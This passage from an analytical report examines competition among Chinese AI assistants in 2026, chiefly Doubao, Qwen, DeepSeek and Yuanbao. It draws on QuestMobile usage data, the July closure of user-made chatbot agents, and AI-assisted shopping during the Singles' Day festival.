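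A company that loses the contest between apps can also try to reach people through phone makers. On 22 September Alibaba introduced Qwen Intelligence, a package of agent software for phone makers (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*).

A permanent win is harder because the main assistants are free to try and their owners improve the underlying models quickly. iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) lists new models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi, Tencent and DeepSeek in a single week of April. A company with a poor model can hope for a much better one within months. But Doubao kept growing through all these releases, so a rival probably needs more than a better model to overtake it.

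Many people also use several assistants. The monthly users of Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek added up to 700 million in September, compared with 546 million for all AI-native apps. If the 546 million counts each person once, at least 77 million people used more than one of the three, or at least 154 million if nobody used all three. The average person opened AI-native apps 88.2 times that month, more than the average for any single leading app, which also suggests that people divide their use among several.

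### The ranking from May to September

A person with three assistants may still use one of them nearly every time, which monthly user counts don't show. Multiplying each app's users by the average number of uses per user gives a rough idea of which app people use most.

| Assistant | Monthly users, May (million) | Monthly users, September (million) | Uses per user, September | Share of all uses of AI-native apps |
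|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 | 419 | 72.0 | 63% |
| Qwen | 167 | 158 | under 20 | under 7% |
| DeepSeek | 130 | 123 | 65.9 | 17% |
| Yuanbao | — | 37 | 38.7 | 3% |

The user counts and uses per user are QuestMobile figures reported by TechNode; 杨, 郝 and 黄; and 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). The shares in the last column are approximations calculated from these figures.

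Doubao's lead is much larger by this measure. It had 2.7 times as many monthly users as Qwen in September, but at least nine times as many uses. Qwen also drops to third place, well behind DeepSeek. DeepSeek lost 7 million monthly users between May and September, but the average number of uses among those who stayed rose 5.8 percent from June to September, while Doubao's average fell 6.1 percent. DeepSeek's users also spent slightly longer in the app each month than Doubao's did. DeepSeek lost its lead in 2025 but still has a large, active audience, which is evidence against the idea that a company that falls behind loses everything.

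The gap in daily users is similar. On 30 September QuestMobile counted 181 million for Doubao and 29 million for Qwen. If that day was typical, Doubao's average monthly user opened it on about 13 days that month, and Qwen's on five or six. Five or six days a month might be normal for a shopping app, but someone who turned to Qwen first for most things would presumably open it more often.

量子位智库 reports a higher figure for Qwen than QuestMobile does, with an average of more than 62 million daily users in September. Its figure for Doubao, more than 200 million, is only about a tenth higher than QuestMobile's, so the two trackers differ mainly over Qwen. They also disagree on whether Qwen is growing. QuestMobile counted 32.5 million daily Qwen users on 23 February, slightly more than at the end of September, while 量子位智库 reported growth of about 40 percent from March to September. Both trackers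 put Doubao far ahead of Qwen.

In May Zhu argued that market shares could still shift materially over short periods, citing Qwen's rapid growth from January to March. By November QuestMobile described the "entrance war" as nearly over, with companies now competing to get existing users to do more. The later figures fit QuestMobile's description better, since the top three kept their order and Doubao pulled further ahead. But this stability had lasted only a few months, and the market's leader had changed twice in 2025.

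QuestMobile also didn't name a single winner. It thought two kinds of product were succeeding: independent apps that can complete a task themselves, and built-in phone features that connect directly to services.

Doubao is also still much smaller than the apps it would have to replace as people's starting point. 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) ranks it 16th among all Chinese apps in the first half of the year. WeChat had 1.154 billion monthly users, Taobao 983 million and Alipay 952 million.

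### Whether the holiday caused the ranking

Doubao had about ten times as many daily users as Qwen or Yuanbao before the campaigns began, so the holiday can't explain why it is first. The gala may have added to that lead, but much of Doubao's growth came later. According to 量子位智库, its average daily users rose from just over 110 million in March to more than 200 million in September. That increase of about 90 million exceeds QuestMobile's count of Doubao's total daily users in early February.

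Some people who first tried Doubao during the gala may have recommended it to others, so the later growth could partly be a delayed effect of the holiday. There is no good way to measure this. By September, Doubao seemed to depend less on newcomers. Its downloads fell about 47 percent from August, but its average daily users rose about 2 percent.

The campaign probably did matter for Qwen. QuestMobile counted 7.1 million daily users before the vouchers and 29 million at the end of September, almost seven months after the last voucher expired. This fourfold increase is the best evidence that any of the four campaigns had a lasting effect. It isn't proof, because Qwen was a new app and Alibaba kept improving it, most obviously by adding the whole Taobao and Tmall catalogue in May. Still, Alibaba entered the contest years after ByteDance and had the second-largest audience within months, so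 starting late didn't greatly hinder it in finding users, though getting them to open the app often has been harder.

Yuanbao kept almost none of its holiday gains. The drop from 114 million monthly users to 37 million somewhat exaggerates the loss, because the first figure is Tencent's and the second is QuestMobile's. A comparison with September 2025, when Yuanbao had nearly 33 million users, is more useful. Yuanbao grew by about 13 percent over the year, while the audience for AI-native apps grew by 82 percent. If it had kept pace, it would have had about 60 million users.

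Of the companies in the contest, Tencent is therefore the best test of the Midway comparison, and Tencent was far from finished. About 30 million people a day were interacting with Xiaowei, its assistant inside WeChat, by November, even though Tencent was still limiting access. QuestMobile counted about as many for Qwen on 30 September, though Tencent's figure includes any kind of interaction. Tencent could start again because it still had WeChat's users and plenty of money. A startup that lost its audience might well not get a second chance, so the comparison would be more convincing if the analyst had applied it to smaller companies.

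### What Doubao and Qwen closed in July

The other large claim from February was that agents would become indispensable daily tools in 2026. A July announcement looks at first like strong evidence against it. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reports that on 15 July both apps would stop letting people create agents, and existing user-created agents would stop working. Users had until 15 October to save their settings and conversations.

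The word "agent" is misleading here. Chinese apps also use it for a chatbot that a user sets up with its own instructions or personality, such as a language tutor or a fictional companion. Most of these chatbots only talk and don't book or buy anything. China's interim rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July, and TechNode links the closures to them. The timing makes that link very likely, though TechNode doesn't quote either company giving the rules as the reason.

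ByteDance and Alibaba both kept working on agents that carry out tasks, and if anything put more effort into them after July than before. ByteDance released the consumer version of its phone assistant in September. On 13 October Alibaba opened applications to try Qwen Go, a personal agent that it showed handling a refund.

The closures may still have affected how much people used the apps. People opened AI-native apps 92.7 times a month in QuestMobile's first-half report and an average of 86.6 times a month in the third quarter, a fall QuestMobile attributes to an "agent ebb". Over the summer, use per person fell for Doubao and rose for DeepSeek, which wasn't part of the announcement. This fits QuestMobile's explanation, but Doubao was also adding many new users, who probably opened it less often than established ones. If QuestMobile is right, some of the frequent use earlier in the year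 came from people chatting with characters.

### Asking questions and delegating tasks

Talking to an assistant has become a daily habit for many people in China. The average Doubao user opens it more than twice a day. QuestMobile found that the average number of uses of search apps had fallen 21.7 percent since August 2025, and time spent on them had fallen 17.2 percent. Assistants are evidently taking over some of the questions people used to type into a search engine, and Doubao comes closest to being a gateway for those questions.

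These habits are weak evidence of whether people delegate tasks to assistants, since someone can ask Doubao ten questions a day and never let it order lunch. Assistants also take up little of people's time. 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026) puts average phone use at 189.8 hours a month, and the average Doubao user spends a little over 1 percent of that on Doubao. But time spent is a poor measure of errands, and a count of completed tasks would be much more useful.

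Alibaba has come closest to publishing such a count. 象先志 reports that nearly 140 million people had tried AI shopping in Qwen by the end of February and 250 million by the company's August results. About 110 million people tried it for the first time after February, mostly without the New Year vouchers. The total grows only when someone shops there for the first time, so the column is wrong to describe these 110 million as users whom Qwen retained.

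That total is larger than the 158 million monthly users QuestMobile counted for Qwen in September, so at least 92 million of the people who had tried shopping in the app didn't open it that month. This is a rough estimate, because Alibaba and QuestMobile may count people differently. The real number of lapsed shoppers is probably higher, since many of the 158 million must have used Qwen only to ask questions.

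As 象先志 points out, nobody outside Alibaba can tell how many of Qwen's active users shop there or how often they buy again. The company's November results didn't provide these figures. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports that the results described Qwen as helping with tasks in more than 20 areas, including shopping, travel and study. That shows what Qwen offers, but people may use very little of it.

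Hotel orders through Doubao rose more than 56 percent over the Mid-Autumn and National Day holidays compared with the period before. ByteDance didn't give the number of orders, so this figure has the same weakness as February's travel figures.

### Singles' Day

Singles' Day, China's largest online shopping festival, now lasts about a month and ends around 11 November. It gave the companies a chance to show that people would buy through an AI without being offered free tea. Alibaba had connected Qwen to Taobao, Douyin had built Doubao into its shopping section, and the retailer JD.com promoted its own assistant, Dongdong.

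The research firm WPIC estimates that about 5 percent of purchases on Douyin in October came through chatbot links (Yu and Hall, 2026, *China’s Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*). The share was above 20 percent for products that people tend to research first, such as food supplements. WPIC's chief executive, Jacob Cooke, called chatbots "still a very new gateway and discovery channel" and expected their share to grow.

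Five percent of purchases on an app with a billion users is a lot, but it is an upper limit on how many an agent completed, because a person who follows a link to a product may still do the rest of the shopping personally. Shoppers also had a financial reason to open Doubao in the second half of the month, since they could collect platform coupons there once Douyin's festival began on 15 October.

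JD.com said nearly 80 million people asked Dongdong for advice during the festival, more than three times as many as in 2025. That is about 12 percent of JD.com's monthly users in the first half of the year, a respectable share for a feature people can easily ignore. This figure, too, counts users whether or not they bought anything.

Advice can still be very valuable to whoever controls the assistant. Liu Bo, the president of Tmall, gave an example in 新华网's *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”* (2026), a report on Xinhua's website. A hiker asks a model about sore knees, reads in the answer that they may lack certain nutrients, and buys a supplement. Liu said such recommendations led to purchases much more often than broadly targeted promotion did. They also give the assistant's owner a motive to suggest deficiencies that the hiker doesn't have. The shopper makes the final decision, but the reason to buy came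 from the assistant. The companies hoped a gateway would give them this power over demand, and it doesn't require an agent.

Ben Cavender, of China Market Research Group, told Yu and Hall that brands could suffer if shoppers relied on an assistant to find products and it left those brands out.

There was no sign that AI made people buy much more overall. Festival sales rose 2.4 percent between 7 and 31 October, according to the data firm Syntun, while China's retail sales had risen 1.1 percent in the year to the end of September. This is weak evidence about AI because many other things affect sales, but it fits the earlier concern that assistants would mostly handle purchases people were going to make anyway. People in the industry told 新华网 that it would take longer to find out whether the extra orders pay for the computing.

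Errands that people dislike may be a better test than purchases of whether agents have become daily tools. Someone who enjoys browsing for clothes has little reason to delegate it, but few people enjoy claiming a refund or checking whether a price has dropped since they paid. Qwen Go is meant to do both of these chores. Continued use for them without coupons would be much better evidence of a habit than another holiday total.

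Trust is another obstacle. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in The Straits Times' *Can WeChat become China's killer AI app?* (2026) that trying an agent is very different from trusting one every day. People can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a mistake by an agent can cost them money. She also notes that Doubao's downloads plunged in May after ByteDance introduced paid tiers, and takes this as a sign that consumers don't want to pay for AI. Most existing users evidently stayed, since Doubao gained almost 14 million monthly users in June.

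Agents seem closer to becoming daily tools among people who use them to earn a living. Zhang Qianchao, who sells custom baseball caps abroad, told 新华网 that he runs his one-person company with more than 80 agents on Accio, Alibaba's AI service for online merchants. Some research trends on foreign social media, while others draft designs or answer enquiries, and he had more than 20 orders from brands in progress during the festival. Over 10 million small and medium-sized businesses use Accio, and 程 reports that 100,000 companies pay for it, only about 1 percent of users but twice as many as a quarter earlier. Those companies presumably find the work worth the price. AI use is also growing among office workers. Workplace AI had 193 million monthly users in October, up 84 percent since July, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Even among merchants, humans remained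 in control, according to people in the industry cited in Yicai Global's *Growing AI Use Marks This Year's Double 11 Shopping Gala* (2026).
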